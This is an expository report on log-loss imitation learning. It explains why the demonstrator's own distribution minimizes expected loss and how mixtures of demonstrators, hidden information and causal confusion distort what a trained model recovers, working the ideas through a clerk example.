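# Log-loss imitation: why its optimum is the demonstrator's own distribution, and what breaks with limited models and data

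## What is log-loss, and what is being imitated?

Log-loss imitation trains a statistical model to behave like a person, a group or another computer system. A trainer gathers records of what that demonstrator did in many situations, then adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the recorded behavior. Large language models are first trained this way, by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that people wrote. Engineers have also trained self-driving cars and robots by imitation. Imitation is popular partly because, in many domains, it is simple to demonstrate the desired behavior and hard to design a reward that elicits it (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

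The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training makes the ones that earn a high numerical score, or reward, more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes imitation as the other main way to train the most advanced AI systems, and one that does not appear to explicitly involve maximizing reward. Developers usually combine the two. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the leading language models are reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a "base policy", which is a pure predictor.

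### The demonstrator and the model

The *demonstrator* is the person, group or system whose recorded behavior the model copies. The *context* is all the input the model receives before it produces its next token or action.

Among written requests with identical files, a clerk might approve 70%, ask for more information on 29% and refuse 1%. The clerk is the demonstrator, the file is the context $x$, and the only part of the clerk's behavior that matters for imitation is the probability $p(a \mid x)$ of each possible action $a$.

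The clerk need not decide at random. There may be a definite reason for a refusal, such as the clerk remembering the applicant. But if that reason is missing from the context, no one working from the file can distinguish the refused request from the approved ones, and the most they can know is how often such requests are refused. The clerk need not be good at the job either. Foster and colleagues call the demonstrator an "expert", as is customary in their field, but they allow it to be any policy, including a suboptimal one. If the 1% of refusals are all mistakes, a perfect imitator makes the same mistakes at the same rate.

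A model is another list of probabilities, $q(a \mid x)$, over the same actions in the same contexts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define both imitators and demonstrators as policies for picking actions given past interactions with an environment. Both are therefore the same type of object, and the closer their probabilities are, the better the imitation. If the model gives the clerk's three actions probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, it refuses exactly as often as the clerk but asks for more information too often.

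### Scoring one action, then many

The log-loss on a single action is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the demonstrator did:

$$\ell(q; x, a) = -\ln q(a \mid x).$$

Log-loss is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if the model gave the recorded action probability 1, and infinite if the model gave it probability 0. Some authors flip the sign and treat the result as a reward to maximize, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They trace the rule back at least to a 1952 paper by Good.

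| Action | Clerk's probability | Model's probability | Loss using the clerk's probability | Loss using the model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| Ask for more information | 0.29 | 0.39 | 1.238 | 0.942 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.605 |

The loss on each record depends only on the probability the model gave to the action that occurred. If the model gives approval 60% and the clerk approves, the loss is 0.511 whether the other 40% goes mostly to questions or mostly to refusals. The model can learn to correct a bad split only from records in which the clerk did something else.

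For a dataset of $n$ recorded decisions, the average log-loss is the mean of the individual losses:

$$\hat{L}(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(a_i \mid x_i).$$

Training searches for the model that makes this number as small as possible. Statisticians knew the procedure under another name long before language models existed. Maximum likelihood picks, out of a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate models, the one under which the whole record was most probable:

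$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(a_i \mid x_i).$$

Maximizing the probability a model gives to the whole record selects the same model as minimizing the total log-loss, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and the minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. If the clerk approved two requests and queried a third, the model gave that record a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.39, or about 0.140. Minus the logarithm of 0.140 is 1.96, which is also the sum of the three losses. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call maximum likelihood the most popular method for estimating probability distributions.

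### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Some of the loss belongs to the clerk. Even a forecaster who knew the clerk's probabilities exactly could not know which request would be the one in a hundred to meet a refusal. The *entropy* of the demonstrator is the average log-loss of that ideal forecaster:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

(The context is fixed here, so it drops out of the notation.) For the clerk the sum is 0.250 + 0.359 + 0.046, which makes 0.655 nats. The *cross-entropy* is the average log-loss of some other model $q$ when the actions still come from the demonstrator:

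$$\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a).$$

For the model with 60%, 39% and 1% it comes to 0.358 + 0.273 + 0.046, or 0.677 nats. The difference between the two is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL divergence for short, which measures how much a forecaster loses on average by using $q$ when $p$ is the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{CE}(p,q) - \mathrm{Ent}(p) = \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

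Here it is 0.022 nats. It is also called the *excess loss* because it equals the expected log-loss minus the demonstrator's entropy.

The model asks for more information about a third more often than the clerk does, yet its expected loss is only about 3% above the ideal. Almost all of the 0.677 comes from the clerk's own unpredictability, which training cannot reduce. A loss figure is therefore of little use for judging an imitation unless we also know the demonstrator's entropy. Estimating that entropy is a research problem in itself when the demonstrator is as complicated as the writers of English. In 1951, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* estimated the entropy of the language from experiments in predicting the next letter of a text from the letters before it.

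KL divergence is not symmetric. Log-loss training minimizes the version above, with the demonstrator first, called *forward KL*. *Reverse KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, averages over what the model does instead of what the demonstrator does. The two are nearly equal for the model in the table (0.022 and 0.023), but they can differ greatly when the clerk or the model gives almost no probability to something the other does. A model that approves 70%, asks in 30% and never refuses has a reverse KL of just 0.010 nats, which makes it look like a better copy than the one in the table. Its forward KL is infinite because the clerk sometimes refuses and the model gives refusal zero probability.

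### From nats to consequences

Few people care about nats for their own sake. They care about whether the model would do about as well as the clerk on something that matters, and *Hellinger distance* links the two. It compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$D_{\mathsf{H}}(p, q) = \sqrt{\sum_a \left(\sqrt{p(a)} - \sqrt{q(a)}\right)^2}.$$

(Some textbooks include a factor of ½ in the definition.) Hellinger distance is useful because it limits how much worse the model can do than the demonstrator. For any score from 0 to 1, the model's average falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance between them. The score could measure the coherence of a text, the correctness of a proof or the satisfaction of an applicant, and the guarantee holds even if nobody wrote the score down or showed it to the model. This guarantee is central to the analysis in *Computational-Statistical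 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025).

For the clerk, the Hellinger distance is 0.106. If every approval scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the clerk averages 0.70 and the model 0.60, a gap of 0.10, so the guarantee is close to tight. The squared Hellinger distance also never exceeds the forward KL, so someone who knew only that the excess loss was 0.022 nats could take the square root and conclude that the clerk's and model's averages on any 0-to-1 score differ by at most 0.148. The permitted gap grows in proportion to the range of the score, so the bound is very loose if the worst outcome is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary one.

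### Next-token prediction and behavior cloning are one procedure

So far the clerk has made single decisions. Most behavior worth imitating comes in sequences, and the number of tokens or actions in a sequence is its *horizon*, written $H$. One approval has a horizon of 1; the letter explaining it might have a horizon of 300 tokens. A model handles a sequence one step at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

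$$q(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} q(a_h \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{h-1}).$$

The log-loss of a letter is the sum of the log-losses of its tokens, each computed with the true earlier tokens as part of the context.

Roboticists arrived at the same recipe from a different direction. They call it *behavior cloning*: record what the demonstrator did in each state of the world, then fit a model that predicts the action from the state, as in any other supervised learning problem. Foster and colleagues write the version with log-loss as

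$$\hat{q} = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ln\frac{1}{q(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)},$$

where $x_h^i$ is the state at step $h$ of the $i$-th recorded sequence and $a_h^i$ is the action that the demonstrator took there. To turn this into language modeling, as Rohatgi and colleagues do, let the state be the text so far, let the action be the next token, and let the world respond to each action by appending the token to the text. The formula is then next-token prediction, symbol for symbol.

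A page of text doesn't respond to its writer, but applicants write back to the clerk. A full record of a case therefore includes their replies, and the probability of the record includes the probabilities of those replies. The replies depend on the applicants and on what the clerk sent them, but not on the model's parameters. Their probabilities are the same for every candidate model, so maximum likelihood over entire case histories reduces to log-loss on the clerk's actions alone.

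The equivalence depends on the loss. The most basic form of behavior cloning counts mismatches between the predicted and recorded actions, and a model of the clerk minimizes that count by always approving. It would then be wrong 30% of the time, whereas a model that drew its actions at random with the clerk's true frequencies would disagree with the clerk about 43% of the time.

### Two gaps between the formula and the clerk

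The average loss $\hat{L}$ is a number about a particular pile of records. What the trainer wants to be small is the *expected loss*, the average over all the contexts that might come up and all that the demonstrator might do in them:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\ln q(a \mid x)\right].$$

Average loss on a sample and expected loss can rank models differently. Suppose the pile holds 100 requests, of which the clerk approved 72, queried 28 and refused none. With a 1% refusal rate, more than a third of such piles would have no refusals. A model that copies the frequencies in the pile (72%, 28% and 0%) has an average loss of 0.593 on these records, compared with 0.603 for the clerk's own probabilities. The copy does better on the sample, but its expected loss is infinite because it gives refusals zero probability. Gneiting and Raftery point out that, under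 suitable conditions, the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones as the sample grows.

Minimizing log-loss can recover the true probabilities only if the model can represent them. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that a model can represent with some setting of its parameters is its *model class*. The class is *well-specified* if it contains the demonstrator's distribution and *misspecified* if it doesn't. A model that can choose any three probabilities that add up to 1 can represent the clerk, but a model that must give asking and refusing equal probability cannot, however many records it is trained on. Foster and colleagues mostly assume the well-specified case. Rohatgi and colleagues study the misspecified case, which can realistically arise when a model with no memory copies someone who acts on the full history, when a model of limited capacity is trained on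 all the text of the internet, or when a small model learns from a larger one.

This report examines the claim that a model trained by log-loss does best, in expectation, by reporting the demonstrator's own probabilities, so that minimizing the loss would give the trainer the intended result. Rewards offer no such assurance. Cohen and colleagues argue that the results can be very bad if an agent's reward departs even rarely from what its designers want. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that training to imitate people directs the same optimizing power at a safe target, which is being indistinguishable from a human. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is more cautious because people have goals of their own and are not always benign, and it describes getting a human-imitating AI to behave well in every context as an open problem.

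## Why is the demonstrator's own distribution the best possible answer?

Some ways of scoring forecasts give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that weather forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to work out the weather, and may then resort to what he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a scoring scheme that could not push forecasters in any undesirable direction, and he thought he had one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

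A trainer needs the same thing from a loss. Training moves a model toward whatever report has the lowest loss, so if that report has the wrong probabilities, more data and computing power only bring the model closer to them.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A *scoring rule* assigns a number $S(q, a)$ to a forecast $q$ once the action $a$ has occurred. Let the number be a loss, so that lower is better. If the actions come from the demonstrator's distribution $p$, a forecaster who reports $q$ has the expected loss

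$$\bar{S}(p, q) = \sum_a p(a)\, S(q, a).$$

The rule is *proper* if $\bar{S}(p,p) \le \bar{S}(p,q)$ for every $p$ and every $q$, so no report does better than the true probabilities. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $q = p$, so every other report does worse. The condition has to hold for every $p$ because the trainer doesn't know the demonstrator's probabilities in advance. Gneiting and Raftery state the definitions with the sign reversed. They believe Winkler and Murphy coined the term "proper" in 1968.

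Counting mistakes gives a proper loss, but not a strictly proper one. Suppose the loss is 0 if the forecast's most probable action occurs and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who reports the clerk's true probabilities (70% approve, 29% ask for more information, 1% refuse) has an average loss of 0.30. A forecaster who reports 51%, 49% and 0% has the same average loss, because approval is still the most probable action. The true probabilities are therefore only one of many reports that minimize the average loss.

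Some rules are worse than that. Suppose the model's score is simply the probability it gave to what happened, with higher scores better. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and grant its intuitive appeal. For the clerk, the expected score is

$$0.70\,q(\text{approve}) + 0.29\,q(\text{ask}) + 0.01\,q(\text{refuse}).$$

Each percentage point of probability that the model moves from asking to approving adds 0.0041 to this sum, however many it has already moved. The best report is therefore 100% approval, which scores 0.700 on average, while the clerk's true probabilities score 0.574. Training on this score would produce a model that approves everything.

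The linear score distorts forecasts of continuous quantities in the same way. A forecaster who believes that a measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 scores 0.282 on average for reporting that curve. The same forecaster scores 0.383 on average for reporting that the measurement is certain to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely. Professionals have also used improper rules. Gneiting and Raftery describe a criterion for choosing between statistical models that adds the variance of the forecast to its squared error. A forecaster can lower the total by claiming to be certain that the outcome will equal the mean.

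### The proof for log-loss

Log-loss is strictly proper. Rearranging the definition of forward KL splits the expected log-loss (the cross-entropy) into two parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = \mathrm{Ent}(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Only the second part depends on the model. We still need to show that forward KL is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions agree.

For that we need Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a curve that bends downward, and for such a curve the average of the logarithms of some numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. The two are equal only if the numbers are all the same. Apply this to the ratios $q(a)/p(a)$, averaged over the actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes:

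$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{a:\,p(a)>0} p(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \;\le\; \ln \sum_{a:\,p(a)>0} p(a)\, \frac{q(a)}{p(a)} = \ln \sum_{a:\,p(a)>0} q(a) \;\le\; \ln 1 = 0.$$

So forward KL is at least zero. It equals zero only if both "at most" signs are equalities. Jensen's step is an equality only if $q(a)/p(a)$ is the same for every action the demonstrator takes. The last step is an equality only if the model puts all its probability on those actions. Then $p$ and $q$ both sum to 1 over the same actions, so their constant ratio must be 1 and $q = p$.

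One model gives the clerk's three actions probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. Dividing these by the clerk's own probabilities gives ratios of 0.857, 1.345 and 1. Weighted by the clerk's probabilities, the ratios average exactly 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. With the same weights, the logarithms of the ratios average −0.022. The forward KL is the difference, 0.022 nats.

The clerk's entropy of 0.655 nats is therefore the lowest expected log-loss any model can achieve, and only the clerk's own probabilities achieve it. A model that gives each action one third has an expected log-loss of 1.099. A model that gives the actions 80%, 19% and 1% has 0.684, and even one that is almost right, with 69%, 29% and 2%, has 0.658.

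Log-loss is lowest at the demonstrator's own distribution because adding probability to an action helps less as the model gives that action more probability. Adding a small amount of probability to an action lowers the expected log-loss at the rate $p(a)/q(a)$. In the 60% model, the rate is 1.17 for approval and 0.74 for asking, so moving probability from asking to approval lowers the loss. As approval gains probability, its rate drops, and at 70% and 29% both rates are 1 and no transfer helps. Under the linear score, the rate is $p(a)$ regardless of how much probability the action already has, so moving probability to approval always improves the score.

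### Every context, and whole sequences

So far the context has been fixed. Averaging over contexts gives

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Ent}(p(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The second term is an average of numbers that are never negative, so it is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. A model that reaches the floor therefore agrees with the demonstrator in every context that has positive probability. (If contexts vary continuously, the exceptions can only make up a set with total probability zero.)

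Suppose a quarter of the clerk's cases involve an incomplete file. If the model copies the clerk perfectly on the complete files and has an excess loss of 0.1 nats on the incomplete ones, its overall excess loss is 0.025 nats. Learning to copy the clerk on the incomplete files too would remove that excess, provided the model can change its answers there without getting worse on the others. A kind of file that never turns up has weight zero, so the loss is the same whatever the model would do with it.

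Sequences need one more step. Because the probability of a letter is the product of its tokens' probabilities (the *chain rule* of probability), the forward KL for whole letters is a sum over tokens, averaged over the letters that the demonstrator writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(a_{1:H} \mid x) \,\|\, q(a_{1:H} \mid x)\big) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{a_{<h} \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, a_{<h}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, a_{<h})\big)\Big],$$

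where $a_{1:H}$ is the whole sequence and $a_{<h}$ is everything before step $h$.

Suppose that after each decision the clerk either attaches a form or doesn't. After an approval, the clerk attaches it half the time, but the model attaches it 60% of the time. After the other two decisions, the model has the right frequencies. The error about the form adds an average of 0.020 nats after an approval, and the clerk approves 70% of requests, so it adds 0.014 nats overall. Together with the 0.022 from the decision itself, this gives the two-step sequence an excess loss of 0.036 nats. The calculation uses the clerk's approval rate of 70% rather than the model's 60% because the earlier steps in the average always come from the demonstrator.

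Each term in the sum is at least zero, so the sum is zero only if every term is. A model that gives the right next-token probabilities after every beginning the demonstrator might write also gives the right probability to every complete text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give this argument for language models and show that it works with any strictly proper rule in place of log-loss, as long as the trainer applies the rule token by token.

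### The Brier and spherical scores

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Brier's own proposal adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting the action that occurred as 1 and the rest as 0:

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(q, a) = (1 - q(a))^2 + \sum_{b \ne a} q(b)^2.$$

Brier's score runs from 0 for a confident, correct forecast to 2 for a confident, wrong one. He illustrated it with ten rain forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time scores 0.44, and saying "no rain" with certainty every time scores 0.60. Brier wrote that anyone who hoped to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones was fooling only himself.

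Averaging the Brier score over the demonstrator's actions gives

$$\bar{S}_{\text{Brier}}(p, q) = 1 - \sum_a p(a)^2 + \sum_a \big(q(a) - p(a)\big)^2.$$

The model appears only in the last sum, which is zero only when $q = p$. As before, one part depends only on the demonstrator and the other measures the model's distance from the demonstrator, here as a squared difference.

The spherical score, by contrast, is a reward. It is the probability of what happened divided by the length of the forecast, treated as an arrow in space:

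$$S_{\text{sph}}(q, a) = \frac{q(a)}{\sqrt{\sum_b q(b)^2}}.$$

The division fixes the linear score. The divided score's average is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the model's arrow and the demonstrator's, so it is highest when the arrows point the same way. Two lists of probabilities that point the same way are identical, because each sums to 1.

| Forecast (approve / ask / refuse) | Log-loss (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Spherical (higher is better) | Linear (higher is better) |
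|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 29 / 1 (the clerk) | 0.655 | 0.4258 | 0.7578 | 0.574 |
| 60 / 39 / 1 | 0.677 | 0.4458 | 0.7450 | 0.533 |
| 90 / 9 / 1 | 0.818 | 0.5058 | 0.7254 | 0.656 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | infinite | 0.4260 | 0.7576 | 0.577 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.6000 | 0.7000 | 0.700 |

Log-loss, Brier and spherical all rank the clerk's probabilities first. Brier and spherical also rank the other four forecasts in the same order. Log-loss ranks them differently because it gives an infinite loss to the model that never refuses, which the other two rules score as almost a perfect copy. Shao and colleagues note that critics fault the logarithm for being unbounded and for reacting strongly to small changes in the forecast. Strict propriety determines only where the optimum is, not how heavily a rule penalizes missing it in one direction or another, so a model that cannot reach the optimum will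 end up in different places under different rules.

### Where the rules come from

In his paper, Brier argues for the score mainly through examples. Two years later, the statistician I. J. Good published the logarithmic rule in a paper on rational decisions. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of propriety back at least to Good's paper. In 1956, McCarthy characterized all proper rules for a finite list of outcomes.

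Leonard Savage studied scoring rules as a way to elicit a person's degrees of belief as accurately as possible. His classic paper appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on its final section, places the paper in the context of at least ten years of discussion between Savage and Bruno de Finetti. In the 1970s, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, proper scoring rules became a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

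A graph can illustrate the theorem that McCarthy and Savage worked toward and that Gneiting and Raftery later proved rigorously and in much greater generality. If we count the clerk's questions and refusals together as non-approvals, the horizontal axis can show the true probability of approval and the vertical axis the expected log-loss. A forecaster who always reports 50% has a log-loss of 0.693 whether or not the request is approved, so their expected loss is a horizontal line. A forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability has an expected loss equal to the entropy, a dome-shaped curve that rises from 0 at 0% to 0.693 at 50% and falls back to 0 at 100%. The line touches the curve only at 50%. At a true probability of 70%, the curve is at 0.611, and the gap of 0.082 is the forward KL.

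Any other fixed report gives a sloping line that touches the dome at that report. Honest reporting is best because the dome never rises above any of these lines. The theorem is that, apart from technical conditions, every proper rule comes from a dome in this way, and every dome gives a proper rule. The rule is strictly proper if the dome has no straight stretches, because then each line touches it only once. The dome is Shannon's entropy for log-loss and $1 - \sum_a p(a)^2$ for the Brier score.

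### Log-loss looks at one probability only

When the clerk approves, a model's log-loss depends only on the probability it gave to approving, but its Brier score also depends on how it split the rest between asking and refusing. A model that reported 60% for approving, 39% for asking and 1% for refusing gets a Brier score of 0.312, while one that reported 60%, 20% and 20% gets 0.240.

A rule is *local* if it depends only on the probability of the action that occurred. Log-loss is local, and the Brier and spherical scores, with three or more possible actions, are not. Bernardo proved in 1979, under some regularity conditions, that every proper local rule has the form

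$$S(q, a) = -A \ln q(a) + B(a), \qquad A \ge 0,$$

and strict propriety requires $A > 0$. The constants hardly matter. Choosing $A = 1/\ln 2$ measures the loss in bits instead of nats, and $B(a)$ adds the same amount whatever the forecast was. As *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows, changes of this kind leave the best report where it was and only rescale the distance from it.

For smooth rules, a short argument shows why nothing else works. Write the loss as $s_a(q(a))$, a separate function for each action. If the model shifts a little probability from action $b$ to action $a$, its expected loss changes at the rate $p(a)\,s_a'(q(a)) - p(b)\,s_b'(q(b))$. At the honest report that rate must be zero, or a small shift would improve on honesty. So for every demonstrator

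$$p(a)\, s_a'(p(a)) = p(b)\, s_b'(p(b)).$$

If we hold $p(a)$ fixed and vary $p(b)$, letting a third action absorb the difference, the left side doesn't change, so both sides must equal some constant, $-A$. Then $s_a'(t) = -A/t$, so $s_a(t)$ must be $-A \ln t$ plus a constant. The argument needs the third action because with only two, fixing $p(a)$ also fixes $p(b)$, and other local rules are possible. One is the Brier score, which for two outcomes is $2(1 - q(a))^2$.

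The theorem matters most when the number of possible outcomes is enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{1351}$ possible letters of 300 tokens. A Brier score for whole letters would require the squared probability of every one. Log-loss requires only the probability of the letter the clerk wrote, which is a product of 300 numbers the model computes anyway. For this reason, Shao and colleagues describe the logarithmic score as the only strictly proper rule that can handle whole texts.

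The obstacle is smaller for single tokens, because a standard language model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step. Shao and colleagues trained models with token-level Brier and spherical losses, but these don't add up across tokens the way log-loss does. The log-losses of a letter's tokens sum to the log-loss of the whole letter, however the text is cut into tokens. The sum of the tokens' Brier scores isn't the letter's Brier score, and it changes with how the text is cut.

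Bernardo defended locality for judging scientific conclusions, arguing that only the probability attached to the truth should count. Gneiting and Raftery think this is open to debate, and atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give some credit for a near miss. When the temperature is 21 degrees, a forecast of 20 is better than a forecast of 35, and a steering angle that is off by one degree is better than one that is off by thirty. Log-loss over separate bins ignores these differences in distance. The *continuous ranked probability score* accounts for them by comparing cumulative probabilities, and it is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. A model that recovers the true probabilities gets the best expected score under either rule, so the dispute is about how to rank models that fall short.

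### Measuring the distance when nobody knows the entropy

The floor is of little practical use if nobody knows where it is. But the floor is the same for every model, so it drops out when we subtract one model's expected loss from another's:

$$L(q_1) - L(q_2) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_2)\big].$$

A trainer who measures a loss of 0.677 for the 60% model and 0.684 for the model that reports 80%, 19% and 1% can conclude, without knowing the clerk's entropy, that the 60% model is closer to the clerk by 0.007 nats of forward KL. This requires measuring both losses on enough records that neither model trained on. But the trainer can't tell from 0.677 alone whether the 60% model could still improve by 0.022 nats or by 0.5.

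A better model gives a lower bound on an earlier model's excess loss. If someone later builds a model with a loss of 0.660, the 60% model must have had an excess loss of at least 0.017. Building better models never proves that the latest one has reached the floor, since an even better one may be possible.

Sometimes the distance can be measured directly. If the demonstrator is another computer model, its probabilities are available, and averaging $\ln p - \ln q$ over its outputs estimates the forward KL. If a clerk handles thousands of identical files, the frequencies of the clerk's decisions estimate the entropy. Neither method works for English text written by people, because the writers' probabilities are unknown and long passages almost never recur with different continuations.

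Subtracting one model's loss from another's is legitimate only if both were evaluated on the same contexts and the same demonstrator. Suppose the clerk approves 99% of one easy kind of file and queries 1%, and a model assigns these actions probabilities of 90% and 10%. Its loss on the easy files is 0.127, far lower than the other model's 0.677, but its excess loss is 0.071, more than three times the other model's 0.022. Its loss is lower only because the easy files have much lower entropy.

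Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, give a small exact example of the same reversal for behavior cloning. They keep one policy fixed and change only how often each context occurs. The log-loss falls by 0.065 nats even though imitation gets worse, with forward KL rising by 0.042, because the demonstrator's average entropy falls by 0.107. This is a calculation on specified distributions, not a robot experiment, but it is enough to establish that a change in loss across datasets does not by itself show a change in imitation.

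Weather forecasters have the same problem when one region is more predictable than another, and they tried to standardize their scores with a *skill score*, which is 0 for a reference forecast and 1 for an ideal one. The ideal forecast is usually one made with the outcome already known, so even a perfect copy of the clerk gets a log-loss skill score of 0.40 when the reference is equal thirds. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster can sometimes raise a skill score by hedging.

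## Which distribution exactly does the trained model recover?

Log-loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrator's own probabilities, $p(a \mid x)$, but this doesn't necessarily reproduce the clerk. The distribution may combine the behavior of several clerks, and it averages over anything they knew that the context leaves out. The loss also doesn't constrain the model at all in contexts that never arise.

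### Two clerks behind one set of probabilities

If the records don't show who handled each request, the best a model can do is predict the office's average behavior, which may not match any one clerk's. Suppose two clerks each handle half the requests. The careful one approves 50%, asks for more information on 48% and refuses 2%. The careless one approves 90%, asks for more information on 10% and never refuses. Neither clerk approves 70%, asks on 29% and refuses 1%, but those are the rates the model should predict. A single clerk who behaved that way would produce the same overall figures.

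In general, the optimum is a mixture:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, p_k(a \mid x),$$

where $p_k$ holds the probabilities of demonstrator $k$, and $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability that $k$ is the one acting, given the context. Any clue about who is acting shifts the weights, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose the context also shows what the same clerk did with the previous request, and that each clerk treats every request independently. If the clerk asked for more information last time, the probability that it was the careful one is

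$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{asked}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.48}{0.5 \times 0.48 + 0.5 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.24}{0.29} \approx 0.83.$$

The best forecast for the next approval is then 0.83 × 50% + 0.17 × 90%, or about 57%.

| What the context shows | Probability of the careful clerk | Approve | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the file | 50% | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| The same clerk approved last time | 36% | 75.7% | 23.6% | 0.7% |
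| The same clerk asked last time | 83% | 56.9% | 41.4% | 1.7% |
| The same clerk refused last time | 100% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% |

A model with these probabilities doesn't behave like an average clerk over a long run of decisions. Its own earlier decisions become part of the context, so after a few of them it is acting almost entirely like one clerk or the other. The result is the same as if someone had tossed a coin at the start to choose a clerk and then let that clerk do all the work. Ten approvals in a row have a probability of 17% under the mixture, because the careless clerk often produces such runs. A model that forgot its earlier decisions and reported 70% each time would produce them only 3% of the time. (This assumes that the model draws its actions with exactly the probabilities it reports. Many systems instead use a "temperature" setting that makes likely actions likelier still.)

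Statisticians sometimes describe text the same way. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as two draws, first a hidden context and then the tokens given that context. For example, a scene set in a bar makes some continuations more likely long after the word "bar" appears, and a predictor that uses only the last few words will miss this effect.

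The mixture weights each clerk by their share of the records rather than equally. If the careless clerk handles three requests for every one the careful clerk handles, the mixture shifts to 80% approvals, 19.5% questions and 0.5% refusals. A language model trained on public text likewise gives more weight to people who publish more. The loss gives no extra weight to the better clerk, but if the records include names, putting the careful clerk's name in the context recovers that clerk's distribution alone.

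### What the clerk saw and the model didn't

The same averaging happens when one clerk acts on information that isn't in the file. Suppose the clerk refuses exactly the 1% of applicants who are listed in a fraud register. The records contain the files and the decisions but not the register, so the best a model can do is give every applicant a 1% probability of refusal.

Among 10,000 applicants, the clerk refuses the 100 on the register. The model also refuses about 100, but it chooses them at random, so on average only one of them is on the register. On average, it therefore refuses 99 people the clerk would have accepted and accepts 99 the clerk would have refused. Its excess loss, measured on the files, is still zero. If the clerk's letters say "I have checked the register", the model will write that sentence as often as the clerk did, although it has not checked the register.

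Adding the register to the context can fix this, but more data of the same kind can't. PulseAugur's *Paper questions next-token prediction utility in language models*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 paper by Francesco Corielli, reports the more general claim that intentions, goals and circumstances shape what people write, and that predicting from the text alone is useful only if the text contains all the relevant information about them. The paper presents document retrieval and tool use as ways to supply the missing information.

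### Causal confusion

Imitation can also go wrong when the context contains everything the demonstrator used, plus something else that is merely correlated with the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both get a low training loss, but the first learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

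Suppose a driver brakes in exactly those seconds when a pedestrian is in the road, which is 5% of the time, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one second earlier. Because braking tends to continue, the driver brakes in 90% of the seconds when the light is on and in about 0.5% of those when it is off. A model that always gives braking a 5% probability has a loss of 0.199 nats, while one that uses only the light has a loss of 0.047. A model that detects pedestrians has zero loss, so it is still the optimum, but the light alone removes three quarters of the loss without any need to recognize pedestrians.

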